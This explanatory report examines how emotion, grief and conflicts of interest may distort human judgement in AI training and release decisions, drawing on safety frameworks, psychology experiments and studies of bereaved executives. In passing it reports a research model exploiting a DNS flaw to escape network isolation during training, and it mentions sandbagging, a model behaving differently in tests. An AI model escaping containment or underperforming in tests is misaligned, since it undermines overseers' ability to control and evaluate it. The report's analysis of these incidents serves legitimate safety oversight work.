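# Emotion, bias and conflicts of interest in high-stakes AI decisions, and the safeguards against them

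## The decisions at issue and what counts as impaired judgement

A high-stakes AI decision is a choice about training, testing, releasing or halting an AI system where an error could cause serious harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. A fairly small number of people inside the developing companies make these choices. They may be grieving a parent, in conflict with a colleague, awaiting the review of a project that took three years, or holding shares whose value depends on a release date. Psychologists, doctors and regulators have long studied whether such circumstances distort professional judgement and what reduces the distortion. Few of them have studied AI developers, so most of the evidence comes from people in other occupations.

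### The decisions and the people who make them

Companies describe how they make these choices in public documents, usually called frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI policy research organisation.

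The earliest decision is whether to believe a test. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model its framework covers and sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score suggesting that the model may have reached a dangerous level of ability. A lower score may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the testers failed to draw it out because they used poor tools or made too little effort. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. It also lists "sandbagging", where a model performs differently in tests than in real use, as a research concern. A person has to judge which explanation is right, because the score alone is not enough to tell.

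Then someone has to decide whether the model has crossed a danger threshold. OpenAI defines two levels, High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, for cybersecurity and for AI self-improvement. A model is High in biology if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. That decision depends heavily on what counts as "meaningful". If a model reaches Critical, the framework calls for a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards.

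OpenAI made such a determination in 2026 about its model Astra. It first announced that Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, then ran more evaluations and concluded in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that it did. Anthropic has had more difficulty reaching clear answers. In the post introducing the third version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that pre-set capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not strong evidence that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial did not resolve the matter, partly because stronger models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway, as a precaution.

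Developers must also decide, sometimes urgently, whether to start or continue a training run, and no formula determines how long a pause or delay should last. On 20 September 2026 a research model in training at OpenAI exploited a flaw in the configuration of DNS, the internet's address system, and gained limited internet access despite the network isolation around it. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The proposal is modelled on safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI concedes that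 matching their rigour is a challenge. Anthropic delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks and said that it had decided this independently of any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report.

Release is the decision that outsiders see. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from sandboxed research to use by employees, and another before it reaches the public. OpenAI has held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, for more safety work. Its framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. If a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protections, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, as long as it says so publicly, does not meaningfully raise the overall risk and stays more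 protective than the rival. To apply this rule, OpenAI has to estimate from outside how good the rival's protections are.

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal leaders, reviews the test reports and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership approves or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the result. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in-house experts draft a risk report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in the company's governance, learn of the decision afterwards. They must explicitly approve it only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' systems pose much of the same risk anyway. So company leaders mostly make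 the final decisions, and a chief executive is also responsible for commercial results.

These arrangements have changed. In May, OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August it was rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Who does the assessing is also disputed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI insists that the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). In November, OpenAI still named the Safety Advisory Group and the board committee, but wrote only that the group "may" review its determinations.

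Better rules would reduce the room for judgement but not eliminate it. OpenAI's framework bases threshold findings on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including how sound the tests were. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, and it has its Responsible Scaling Officer make "judgment calls" about what the policy means. Numerical limits would not necessarily help. OpenAI has proposed tying shared capability limits to perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, alongside other evaluations. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's own chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify the figures OpenAI publishes.

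### Feelings, interests and errors

Integral emotion comes from the decision itself, such as fear of what a model might do, while incidental emotion has an unrelated cause, such as grief for a parent. *The Arithmetic of Emotion* (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2016) makes the same distinction, treating integral feeling, unlike incidental feeling, as part of how a person represents the option under consideration. *The role of emotions in cancer patients’ decision-making* gives the example of a patient who fears a diagnosis and is still angry about an argument with a spouse. The fear is relevant to the choice of treatment, and although the anger should not influence that choice, it can affect how the patient handles information about treatment.

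An evaluator at an AI company could easily have feelings unrelated to a decision and feelings about the decision itself at the same time, for example after attending a funeral last week and reading a log this morning of a model getting past its network isolation. Västfjäll and colleagues found that researchers had seldom studied the two kinds of feeling together, so their combined effect was largely unknown. The specific emotion also matters, since fear tends to reduce risk-taking and anger tends to increase it, according to *Fear From Afar, Not So Risky After All*.

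Bias is error that leans in one direction on average, as when a reviewer regularly underrates danger. Noise is unwanted scatter between judgements that should be the same. A reviewer who passes a file on Monday but would fail the identical file on Thursday is noisy, though their errors may not lean either way over the year.

A conflict of interest exists when someone's private interest could influence a judgement they owe to others. An evaluator who owns shares in the company she is evaluating has one even if all her judgements are sound. Anthropic applies this standard to the external reviewers of its risk reports. It excludes anyone with a financial interest in the company, or a family, romantic or household tie to someone who works there, whether or not that interest or tie has ever influenced them.

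Motivated reasoning, by contrast, is the act of weighing evidence so that it favours the conclusion one wants. People often do this by scrutinising unwelcome results more than welcome ones. For example, an evaluator who hopes for a release might ask for three repetitions of an alarming result and none of a reassuring one. OpenAI's framework lets the Safety Advisory Group call for deeper research whenever it needs more evidence. This power is sensible, but a group could use it unevenly without breaking any rule.

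Someone with any of these motives can still be right. If an engineer who is furious with her manager reports that test questions leaked into a model's training data, others can check the data to see whether they did. A grieving colleague who votes to halt a run may have read the evidence more thoroughly than anyone else in the room, and an executive with a large shareholding who calls a model safe may be correct. When others can check a claim, they don't need to consider the motive behind it. Motive deserves more attention when the claim rests on a judgement that nobody can readily check, and the frameworks leave many decisions to such judgements.

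Emotion does not always distort judgement. *How much Fear?*, a study of attitudes to wildlife conservation, points out that anxiety about a decision can be a useful signal to proceed with caution. An evaluator who feels uneasy about a transcript may have noticed something she cannot yet put into words, and a procedure that told her to ignore the feeling could lose a real warning. Her unease is not proof, so it makes sense to ask what caused it and then test for that. Cancer patients and people with views on wildlife are very different from AI evaluators, so the distinction between the two kinds of emotion probably applies to evaluators better than any measured effect does.

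### How anyone could tell

Detecting impaired judgement requires comparing a decision with something else, ideally a known outcome, which AI companies rarely have. They never learn what a blocked model would have done in the world. A released model that causes no disaster may have been safe, or it may have been dangerous and caused no disaster because of good safeguards or luck. The closest substitute for a known outcome is a later, better test. A company could, for example, score each reviewer's early opinion of a model like Astra against the eventual finding.

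Another approach compares a reviewer's own judgements at different times, either by giving her the same file twice, some weeks apart, or by comparing her record before and after a bereavement. This rules out differences in temperament as an explanation, since a cautious person is cautious in both periods. But it needs many similar cases, and a company makes few threshold determinations, each about a different model.

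The remaining comparison is with people who see the same evidence but lack the feeling or the interest. Anthropic's external review could come close to this, because outsiders without a stake read a nearly complete risk report and publish their disagreements. The policy requires this review only when a report covers highly capable models and its public version omits important information, or when the Trust asks for one. A disagreement between insiders and outsiders would not show which group is right. It could also reflect a difference in knowledge, because people who own shares in a company often know its systems better. Experimenters avoid this problem by inducing mild anger or fear in randomly chosen volunteers, but they cannot randomly assign a bereavement.

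### Two ways for a reviewer to get worse

Signal detection theory is a standard method for analysing yes-or-no judgements made under uncertainty. It distinguishes a change in someone's tolerance for risk from a decline in their ability to tell the two kinds of case apart.

Suppose a reviewer reads the file on each model and gives it a concern score. Scores for safe models are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and scores for dangerous models are normally distributed with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. The reviewer blocks every model that scores above 1. This threshold is one standard deviation above the mean for safe models and one below the mean for dangerous models, so the reviewer blocks about 16% of safe models (false alarms) and lets through about 16% of dangerous ones (misses).

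In symbols, let *c* be the cut-off, *d* the distance between the two means and Φ(*x*) the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. Then:

miss rate = Φ(*c* − *d*)

false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ(*c*)

Now change one thing at a time.

| Reviewer | *d* | *c* | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 1 | 16% | 16% |
| More tolerant of risk | 2 | 1.5 | 31% | 7% |
| Less discerning, cut-off halfway | 1.5 | 0.75 | 23% | 23% |
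| Less discerning, stricter cut-off | 1.5 | 0.5 | 16% | 31% |

The tolerant reviewer still tells safe models from dangerous ones as well as before, but she needs to be more alarmed before she acts. As a result, misses nearly double while false alarms fall by more than half. Moving the cut-off back to 1 undoes all of the damage, and a written rule or a different decision-maker could do that. Training her in model evaluation would not address the shifted cut-off.

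No cut-off restores the original performance of the less discerning reviewer. A stricter one brings his misses back to 16%, but he then blocks 31% of the safe models. He needs clearer evidence, more time, perhaps a week at home, or a colleague's independent reading (requiring two approvals is a separate safeguard with its own drawbacks). Noise alone can make a reviewer less discerning. If his reading of each file adds random error with a standard deviation of about 0.9, the total standard deviation grows from 1 to about 1.33, and a gap of 2 between the means is then only 1.5 standard deviations.

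A high cut-off can be correct. If safe and dangerous models are equally common and both kinds of error are equally harmful, the best cut-off is 1. If safe models are about 2.7 times as common as dangerous ones, it is 1.5, which is where the tolerant reviewer put it. If the numbers are equal but a miss does ten times the harm of a false alarm, the best cut-off drops to about −0.15. At that cut-off, the reviewer misses fewer than 2% of dangerous models and blocks more than half of the safe ones. The choice of how much risk to accept belongs to whoever has the authority to make it. The tolerant reviewer's judgement is impaired if her organisation settled on 1 and her anger or her bonus led her to use 1.5.

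Telling the two faults apart requires both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate. A company that knew only that misses had risen could not tell whether its reviewers had become bolder or less perceptive. But AI companies can seldom count false alarms, because nobody finds out whether a blocked model would have been harmless. A company could address this by slipping test cases with known answers into the reviewers' ordinary work. For example, it could include files on models deliberately trained to have a dangerous ability and files on models known to lack it.

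## Laboratory experiments on anger, fear and sadness

In most experiments on incidental emotion, a psychologist randomly assigns volunteers to be made angry, frightened or sad, then offers them a gamble unrelated to the cause of the feeling. Because the assignment is random, any difference in how the groups gamble is probably due to the induced mood. Since 2000, psychologists have used such experiments, along with questionnaires about temperament, to test one theory in particular, which has held up only in part.

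### The appraisal-tendency framework

Older theories sorted feelings by valence, meaning whether they are pleasant or unpleasant. Anger and fear are both unpleasant, so these theories predicted that they would affect judgement in the same way. In 2000 the psychologists Lerner and Keltner proposed the appraisal-tendency framework, which predicts that anger and fear have opposite effects.

The framework starts from appraisals, the quick judgments about a situation that come with an emotion. It uses six: how pleasant the situation is, how much effort it will take, how much attention it demands, how certain it is, how far anyone can control it, and who is responsible. Anger and fear differ on certainty and control, since an angry person is sure of what happened and feels able to do something about it, while a frightened person does not know what will happen and feels unable to affect it.

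The central claim is that an appraisal carries over to unrelated matters. Someone who has just felt certain and in control keeps seeing new situations as certain and controllable until the problem behind the emotion is resolved. A danger looks smaller when its outcome seems predictable and controllable, so anger should make people more optimistic about risks and readier to take them, and fear should do the reverse. An evaluator who has just argued furiously with her landlord would find an ambiguous test result less worrying than on a calm day. If she were waiting for a relative's biopsy result, she would find the same test result more worrying.

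In *Fear, anger, and risk*, Lerner and Keltner (2001) reported four studies in support of the framework. In one, people chose between a disease-control programme that would save a known number of people and one that might save everyone or nobody. People with fearful temperaments tended to avoid the gamble, while those with angry temperaments were more willing to take it. In another, 601 people estimated their chances of experiencing various life events. Angry people's estimates were closer to happy people's than to fearful people's. A theory based on valence cannot easily explain this, but the framework can, because happiness, like anger, comes with a sense of certainty and control. The difference between angry and fearful people was much smaller for unambiguous events. Only the fourth study induced the emotions.

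Other scholars had cited this paper nearly 5,000 times by March 2022, but apparently no one had published a direct replication. Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025) published one in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*. They had doubts about the original statistics. Some results had p values of 0.055 and 0.08, just above the usual limit of 0.05, and Lerner and Keltner had noted in a footnote that their tests were one-tailed, meaning they counted only differences in the predicted direction. One study had also compared small groups with extreme scores instead of using everyone's answers.

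Reviewers approved the new plan before Lu and colleagues collected any data. In an online study of 780 Americans, they found the predicted links between temperament and optimism about risk in general, positive events and ambiguous events, but not for negative events or the choice between a safe and a risky option. The last two results matter most here, because someone reviewing an AI model estimates the chance of something bad and then decides whether to accept that risk. Lu and colleagues also could not confirm the framework's prediction that hopeful people judge ambiguous events much as fearful people do, since hope is pleasant but comes with little certainty or control.

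Chambers (2024), in *Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework*, recommended the replication after peer review. One reviewer called it partially successful and asked for equivalence tests, which, unlike a non-significant result alone, can show that an effect is too small to matter. Lu and colleagues left out the study that induced emotions, so their results concern angry and fearful temperaments more than passing moods.

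### What happens in an experiment

*Revisiting the Effects of Anger on Risk-Taking* (Ferrer, Maclay and colleagues, 2017) reports three experiments on passing moods. In the first, 106 young adults from a university sat in private cubicles and rated their current feelings on nine-point scales. Some then wrote in detail about an incident that had made them angry, others about one that had made them sad, and a neutral group about their evening activities. The anger group then watched a clip from *My Bodyguard*, the sadness group one from *The Champ*, and the neutral group one from a documentary on the Great Barrier Reef.

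Next they played a computer game, the Balloon Analogue Risk Task. Each pump of a balloon adds five cents to its value, and the player can stop and bank the money at any time. If the balloon bursts first, the player gets nothing for it. The balloon is equally likely to burst at any pump from the first to the 64th, but the experimenters do not tell players the odds. Someone who plans to stop after *k* pumps keeps the money with probability (64 − *k*)/64, which gives:

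expected earnings per balloon = 5*k* × (64 − *k*)/64 cents

Planning to stop at 32 pumps earns the most, 80 cents on average. Planning to stop at either 16 or 48 earns an average of 60 cents. A timid player can therefore earn more by taking more risk, up to 32 pumps. Ferrer and colleagues scored each person on a combination of pumps and earnings, so the scores partly reflected luck.

In the first experiment, the angry group took more risks than the combined sad and neutral groups, by 0.31 standard deviations. Two follow-ups, with 64 and 78 people, found no overall difference between angry and neutral participants. Across all three experiments, anger raised risk-taking by an average of 0.17 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.31 to 0.65, so the true effect could easily be zero. Men and women responded differently. Angry men took more risks than neutral men (by 0.54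 standard deviations), while angry women took slightly fewer than neutral women (by 0.21, not significant), even though the women in the follow-ups had become just as angry as the men.

The angry men also earned more money than the neutral men, because the game rewarded boldness. Ferrer and colleagues point out that the angry men would earn less than the neutral men in a game that rewarded caution.

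Anger may also affect women. The three experiments together had 248 participants, and the confidence interval for women, from −0.93 to 0.52, includes sizeable effects in either direction.

### How large the effects are

Combining many such studies gives steadier estimates. *The influence of fear on risk taking* (Wake, Wormwood and Satpute, 2020) pooled 136 effects from 68 separate samples, with 9,544 participants in all. More fear was associated with more caution, with an average correlation of *r* = 0.22 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). But many of the studies compared people with anxious and calm temperaments, or patients with anxiety disorders and healthy people, instead of inducing fear. The average effect was largest in the comparisons with patients, at about 0.33, and only about 0.15 in experiments that induced fear.

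With a correlation of 0.15, a randomly chosen frightened participant would be more cautious than a randomly chosen calm one about 58 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. At 0.22 it would be about 63 times. Both figures assume equal groups and bell-shaped scores. A correlation of 0.15 also means that fear accounts for about 2% of the variation in risk-taking.

The individual correlations behind these averages varied widely, from 0.84 to −0.52, where a negative figure means that frightened people took more risks. Across 53 comparisons, Wake and colleagues found no significant relationship between the strength of fear and the size of its effect. This counts somewhat against the idea that fear itself causes the effect, but comparing studies that used different tasks is a crude way to test whether more fear has a larger effect.

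Emotion might have more influence when the stakes are larger. In the same analysis, the average correlation was 0.30 when participants could win something real and 0.16 when they could not. This gap is unreliable evidence, however, because the two highest correlations in the real-reward group (0.80 and 0.84) come from a single study of anxious patients.

 

*The influence of incidental emotions on decision-making under risk and uncertainty* (2022), a review of 28 experiments, found that different emotions had different effects, only partly as the framework predicts. Its small samples made the variation hard to explain. It found no sign that financial consequences changed the effects.

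*Emotions and financial risk-taking in the lab (2023)* pools 114 effects from 26 articles on a narrower topic, gambling or investing money. Fear made people slightly more averse to risk, while anger, sadness and happiness had no effect on average. The pooled evidence on financial choices therefore does not support the framework's best-known prediction, which is about anger.

All these averages could be too high if researchers tended to publish only significant results. Wake and colleagues calculated that it would take 10,264 unpublished null results to make their average non-significant. They also found that very low p values were more common than values just under 0.05, as a real effect should produce. These checks make it unlikely that selective publication explains the whole relationship between fear and caution. They are less informative about the size of the relationship, and they pool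 studies of induced fear with studies of temperament and clinical anxiety.

A large experiment with a detailed analysis plan fixed in advance avoids much of this problem. *Incidental emotions and financial risk-taking* (2026) reports one with 7,000 online participants, nearly three-quarters as many as in Wake and colleagues' samples combined. The researchers used two film clips for each set of emotions and paid participants according to their choices. The clips produced large changes in the intended feelings. Risk-taking did not differ significantly between the pleasant and unpleasant conditions, or between people who had watched a clip and people who had not.

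This is the strongest evidence on whether a passing mood changes people's choices in financial gambles, and it suggests any effect is small. Film clips may be a weak method. In Wake and colleagues' data, the six effects from video clips averaged only 0.08, compared with about 0.3 for still pictures and written scenarios. But in a pre-registered experiment in *Fear From Afar, Not So Risky After All*, participants thought about things currently frightening or angering them in their own lives, and there was no overall difference between the two emotions either.

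### When the effects change direction

Most of these gambles depend on a random device such as a lottery. Kugler, Connolly and Ordóñez (2012), in *Emotion, Decision, and Risk*, compared lotteries with games whose outcome depended on another person, and paid substantial sums in both. In the lotteries, frightened participants avoided risk more than angry ones, as the framework predicts. In the two-person game, they avoided risk substantially less. When the researchers kept that game's options and payoffs but replaced the other player with a lottery, the original pattern returned.

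Wake and colleagues suggest that this may be because the financially safe option in the two-person game, refusing to cooperate, carried a social risk, so frightened players had something to fear either way. Decisions about AI systems often involve both technical uncertainty, such as whether a model will misbehave, and uncertainty about other people, such as whether a rival will release a similar model first. Fear could conceivably make an executive bolder about one and more cautious about the other.

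The effect of an emotion on risk judgements also depends on what caused it. Ferrer and Ellis's *Preliminary evidence for differential effects of integral and incidental emotions* (2021) reports eight experiments in which 5,336 participants were made to feel fear or anger, then asked about either the threat that had provoked the feeling (integral emotion) or an unrelated threat (incidental emotion). Incidental anger lowered people's estimates of risk, while integral anger raised them. Where both kinds of emotion had effects in the same direction, the integral kind had the larger effect. An evaluator who is angry because a team hid a bad test result may therefore see more danger in the model, while one who is angry about a parking fine may see less. A manager would need to know the cause of the anger to tell which way it would push the evaluator's judgement.

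Whether a choice is worded as a gain or a loss may also matter. Habib, Cassotti and colleagues (2015), in *Fear and anger have opposite effects on risk seeking*, showed students angry or fearful faces before each choice between a gamble and a sure amount of equal expected value. When the sure option was described as money they could keep, students who saw angry faces gambled 50% of the time, the control group 36% and those who saw fearful faces 25%. When the same option was described as money lost, the groups did not differ. The final sample had only 63 students, and the gap between fear and control was significant only on a one-tailed test. Still, the lack of an effect for losses is relevant to safety decisions, which are mostly about avoiding harm. Wake and colleagues found 32 effects for choices framed as gains and only five for losses, and the five averaged slightly below zero. The difference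 between the gain and loss effects was not significant, and five effects are too few to settle whether it is real.

Results also conflict on whether emotion changes people's estimates of a risk or their willingness to take it. Lerner, Gonzalez and colleagues (2003), in *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism*, studied a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Fear increased their estimates of risk and the precautions they planned, and anger decreased both. Together with Ferrer and Ellis's results and the partly successful replication by Lu and colleagues, this makes the evidence for an effect on estimates look stronger than the evidence for an effect on choices. But Kugler and colleagues found a change in willingness without a change in perceived risk, and Wake and colleagues found effects of about the same size on both.

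The answer would affect where an AI company should look for emotional bias. If emotion mainly alters estimates, it could distort a technical report before the report reaches the executives who make the final decision. If it mainly alters willingness, the decision could be skewed even if the report is sound.

### From gambles to decisions about AI

The participants in these experiments were mostly students or online volunteers, and the experimenters chose none of them for technical expertise. Their moods were also brief. Ferrer and colleagues had to remind participants of their angry or sad essays partway through the first experiment to keep the feeling from fading. Such a mood has time to pass during a release review that lasts several weeks. An urgent decision, such as whether to halt a training run tonight, is closer to the laboratory situation.

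The stakes were also tiny. The balloon game paid five cents a pump, and the students who looked at angry faces played for imaginary money. Nobody can extrapolate from such sums to a decision that might kill thousands of people. People might take more care when the stakes are that high, or the decision itself might provoke fear strong enough to override any unrelated mood.

In a recent experiment slightly closer to real conditions, Masters, Lloyd and Starmer (2025, *Do emotional carryover effects carry over?*) showed 186 students either a frightening scene from *The Shining*, a neutral documentary, or real news reports about BSE, the cattle disease that spread to people in the 1990s. The news reports were meant to provoke a natural mixture of fear, anger, sadness and disgust. The students then stated how much guaranteed money they would accept in place of a chance to win £12 in each of two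 lotteries. In one, they drew from a bag with ten red and ten blue discs. In the other, they did not know the proportions.

The mood affected these valuations more after the news reports than after the film scene, and more when the odds were unknown. AI developers also face mixed feelings and unknown odds, so tidy experiments might understate the problem. But the effect appeared only in men, and how frightened a student said he felt did not predict how he valued the lotteries. Masters and colleagues doubt that specific emotions explain the effect.

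The most serious limitation is that a lottery requires almost no understanding. Someone choosing between £5 and a draw from a bag does not have to notice, as an evaluator does, that a test was badly run. In signal detection terms, these experiments can detect a change in someone's cut-off, but they provide very little evidence about whether anger or fear makes a person worse at telling a dangerous model from a safe one. For example, an emotion could have no effect on how someone gambles and still make them skip a page of a test log.

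### Sadness and grief

The framework makes no clear prediction for sadness. Sad people feel less certainty and control than angry people, which should make them more cautious. But sadness also comes from loss, and Ferrer and colleagues cite evidence that it makes people seek rewards to compensate, which could make them bolder. Han, Lerner and Keltner, in *Feelings and Consumer Decision Making*, separate research on how emotion affects what people will pay from research on its effect on risk, so a result about spending would not show whether sadness makes people more cautious or bolder.

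Sadness seems to have little effect on gambling. Sad participants in Ferrer and colleagues' first experiment played the balloon game much as neutral participants did. Neither the 2023 meta-analysis nor the experiment with 7,000 people found an average effect of sadness on financial risk-taking. Some contrary evidence comes from *Chasing emotional losses*, which links worse moods to more risk-seeking, both between people and within the same person at different times. The paper suggests that people who feel bad choose long shots with large rewards in the hope of feeling better. However, that result concerns unpleasant feelings in general, not sadness specifically.

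These syntheses do not treat grief as a category. The closest the experiments come is the clip from *The Champ* in which a boy cries over his dying father. It makes viewers sad for a few minutes, but they have not lost anyone. A bereaved person may feel sadness, anger, fear and guilt in the same afternoon, sleep badly for weeks and have a funeral to arrange. If a carried-over appraisal lasts until the problem behind it is resolved, a death might affect someone's judgement for a very long time, since nothing resolves it. Researchers cannot test this with a mood that fades before the end of a balloon game, so direct evidence has to come from bereaved people.

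## Professionals after a bereavement or an upset

Researchers can study the effects of real grief by looking at deaths unrelated to the bereaved person's work, which economists call a natural experiment. For example, the death of a fund manager's mother does not change the prospects of the shares he holds. If he then invests differently and similar managers do not, his bereavement is the most likely reason. Fund managers and chief executives suit this method well because their decisions leave a long record.

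### Investment decisions after a parent's death

Liu, Sulaeman and colleagues (2023), in *Life is Too Short?*, studied 304 US mutual funds and 295 large US companies. Using a database of public records, they found 161 deaths among the parents of fund managers and 317 among the parents of chief executives. They paired each fund with another that had the same investment objective, a similar size and a manager of about the same age, and they paired companies by industry, size and the chief executive's age.

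One of their measures is tracking error, which is how far a fund's daily returns stray from those of similar funds. In the four months around a parent's death, the bereaved managers' average tracking error fell from 5.98% to 5.55%, while the comparison funds' average went from 5.66% to 5.63%. The estimated effect of the death is the first change minus the second:

(5.55 − 5.98) − (5.63 − 5.66) = −0.40 percentage points

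This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a calmer stock market. It would mislead if the two groups had already been following different trends, but Liu and colleagues checked an earlier period and found no sign of that. They also counted the two months before a death as part of the event, because most deaths follow a known illness and a manager may already be grieving.

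The table gives Liu and colleagues' main results. Active share is the proportion of a portfolio that differs from the combined holdings of similar funds. Rounding accounts for small mismatches.

| Measure and period | Bereaved managers | Comparison group | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking error, 2 to 12 months after | 5.98% → 5.26% | 5.66% → 5.64% | −0.69 points |
| Active share, 2 to 3 quarters after | 81.5% → 80.5% | 81.7% → 82.1% | −1.43 points |
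| Capital spending as a share of assets, next year | 6.7% → 5.8% | 6.2% → 6.3% | −1.05 points |
| Acquisitions per company, next year | 0.49 → 0.32 | 0.39 → 0.43 | −0.20 |
| Return on assets, year of the death | 5.5% → 4.6% | 4.5% → 5.0% | −1.41 points |

The bereaved fund managers took fewer independent positions and moved just over 1% of their portfolios from smaller companies to the largest ones. The bereaved chief executives did not clearly cut capital spending in the year of the death, but they spent less in each of the next three years. They also made fewer acquisitions, although the fall in the second year was not statistically significant. The sample shrank from 309 companies in the year of the death to 144 three years later.

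All of these changes suggest greater caution. Liu and colleagues also cite a survey of almost 5,000 Australians, which found that deaths in the family made people more averse to risk. The effects are moderate, however. Tracking error fell by about 12% of its starting level, and the bereaved managers' portfolios remained much the same.

### Caution and worse results

The bereaved managers also performed worse. Liu and colleagues measured fund performance by alpha, the part of a return that broad market movements do not explain. Compared with the matched funds, alpha fell by a total of 1.40 percentage points over the four months around the death and about 3.5 points over fifteen months, with no clear gap in the second year. Among the companies, return on assets fell in the year of the death, though more than a third of the estimated effect arose because the comparison companies improved.

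An earlier draft, *Cost of Bereavement* (Shu, Sulaeman and Yeung, 2016), put the fall in fund returns at around 3 percentage points. It counted 1,195 funds instead of 304, but both versions started from the same 2,047 managers, so the similar result is not independent confirmation.

The draft attributes the loss to weakened thinking, while the published paper emphasises a greater aversion to risk. In signal detection terms, the first is reduced discernment and the second is a shift in the cut-off.

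Caution alone does not explain the returns very well. Before the death, the bereaved managers' funds had an average alpha of −0.04% a month and the matched funds −0.09%, so the bereaved managers had almost no advantage to lose. A manager who copied his peers more closely should have earned about as much as they did. Instead, the bereaved managers' alpha dropped to −0.34% a month around the death, while the matched funds' was −0.04%. Something else probably went wrong, such as poorly chosen or badly timed trades.

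Shu and colleagues found some direct signs of this. Bereaved managers traded less, but their funds' returns worsened relative to what the listed holdings would have earned, which suggests that each trade cost more. They also sold their big winners and big losers sooner.

The timing of the companies' fall in profitability supports the same conclusion. Profitability fell in the year of the death, before the clear cuts in investment, and showed no clear difference in later years, when investment was lower. Reduced investment therefore cannot easily explain the fall.

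Professionals can also be more cautious without getting worse results. *Till Death (or Divorce) Do Us Part* (Betzer, Limbach and colleagues, 2021) studied fund managers whose parents had died or divorced before the managers turned 20. These managers took up to 20% less risk, and the link was stronger if the disruption had come between the ages of 5 and 15. They performed neither better nor worse than other managers. But they were more prone to the disposition effect, a bias towards selling shares that have risen rather than shares that have fallen.

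This comparison is weaker evidence of cause than studies of deaths during someone's career. People who become fund managers after a difficult childhood may be unusual in other ways, and cautious funds may prefer to hire them. Betzer and colleagues controlled for family background and for lasting differences between funds, which reduces these problems but doesn't eliminate them. If the association is real, an old loss can make someone more careful without making them less capable. A recent loss seems to harm performance somewhat as well.

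### Grief or lost time

A death also takes up time. The manager may have to travel, arrange a funeral, settle an estate and look after other relatives. If lost time explains the results, we can learn little about emotion from them.

Liu and colleagues argue that emotion is the main cause, and they tested several alternatives. They found a sale of the parent's house, which could distract someone for months, after only 24 of 133 deaths, and only nine of those sales came more than a year after the death. An inheritance could make a manager less interested in bonuses, but the parent's home was typically worth less than a tenth of the chief executive's annual pay, and larger inheritances were not associated with larger effects. Managers with young children, who might have wanted more time at home, did not change more than others. The chief executives also did not hold fewer earnings calls, give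 fewer television interviews or make fewer voluntary disclosures.

These tests are strong evidence against inheritance as the explanation. They are weaker evidence against distraction, since a chief executive can join every scheduled call and still spend less time thinking about an acquisition. Caring for a widowed parent could also take years, and none of the tests addresses that directly. The three-year fall in capital spending seems too long to be explained by distraction, but cancelling a project in the first month of grief would also lower spending in later years.

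Unexpected deaths provide more positive evidence for emotion, because they should cause more distress. Liu and colleagues searched obituaries for causes of death and found that nearly all their estimates were larger after sudden deaths. But they could identify only 16 sudden deaths among the chief executives' parents and three among the fund managers' parents. They then used the parent's age, treating the youngest third of deaths as unexpected, and again found larger effects. For chief executives, that third included parents who died at 79, which few people would consider unexpected. A sudden death also disrupts work more, because nobody has arranged cover, so lost time could explain these results nearly as well as grief.

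The draft's comparison with index funds has the same weakness. Shu and colleagues found no fall in performance at index funds run by bereaved managers. This supports the view that the managers' own decisions caused the losses at other funds, because an index fund copies a published list of shares and needs few decisions. But an index fund would also perform normally if its manager were barely in the office, so the comparison doesn't rule out absence as the cause of the losses elsewhere.

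Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2010), in *Do CEOs Matter?*, gave more weight to lost time. They used Danish civil records to find deaths among the spouses, children, parents and parents-in-law of chief executives, mostly at much smaller companies than the American ones. After a relative's death, operating return on assets fell by 0.7 percentage points compared with the rest of the industry, from an average of nearly 8%. The effect largely disappeared by the third year. Similar deaths in the families of board members had no clear effect on profits.

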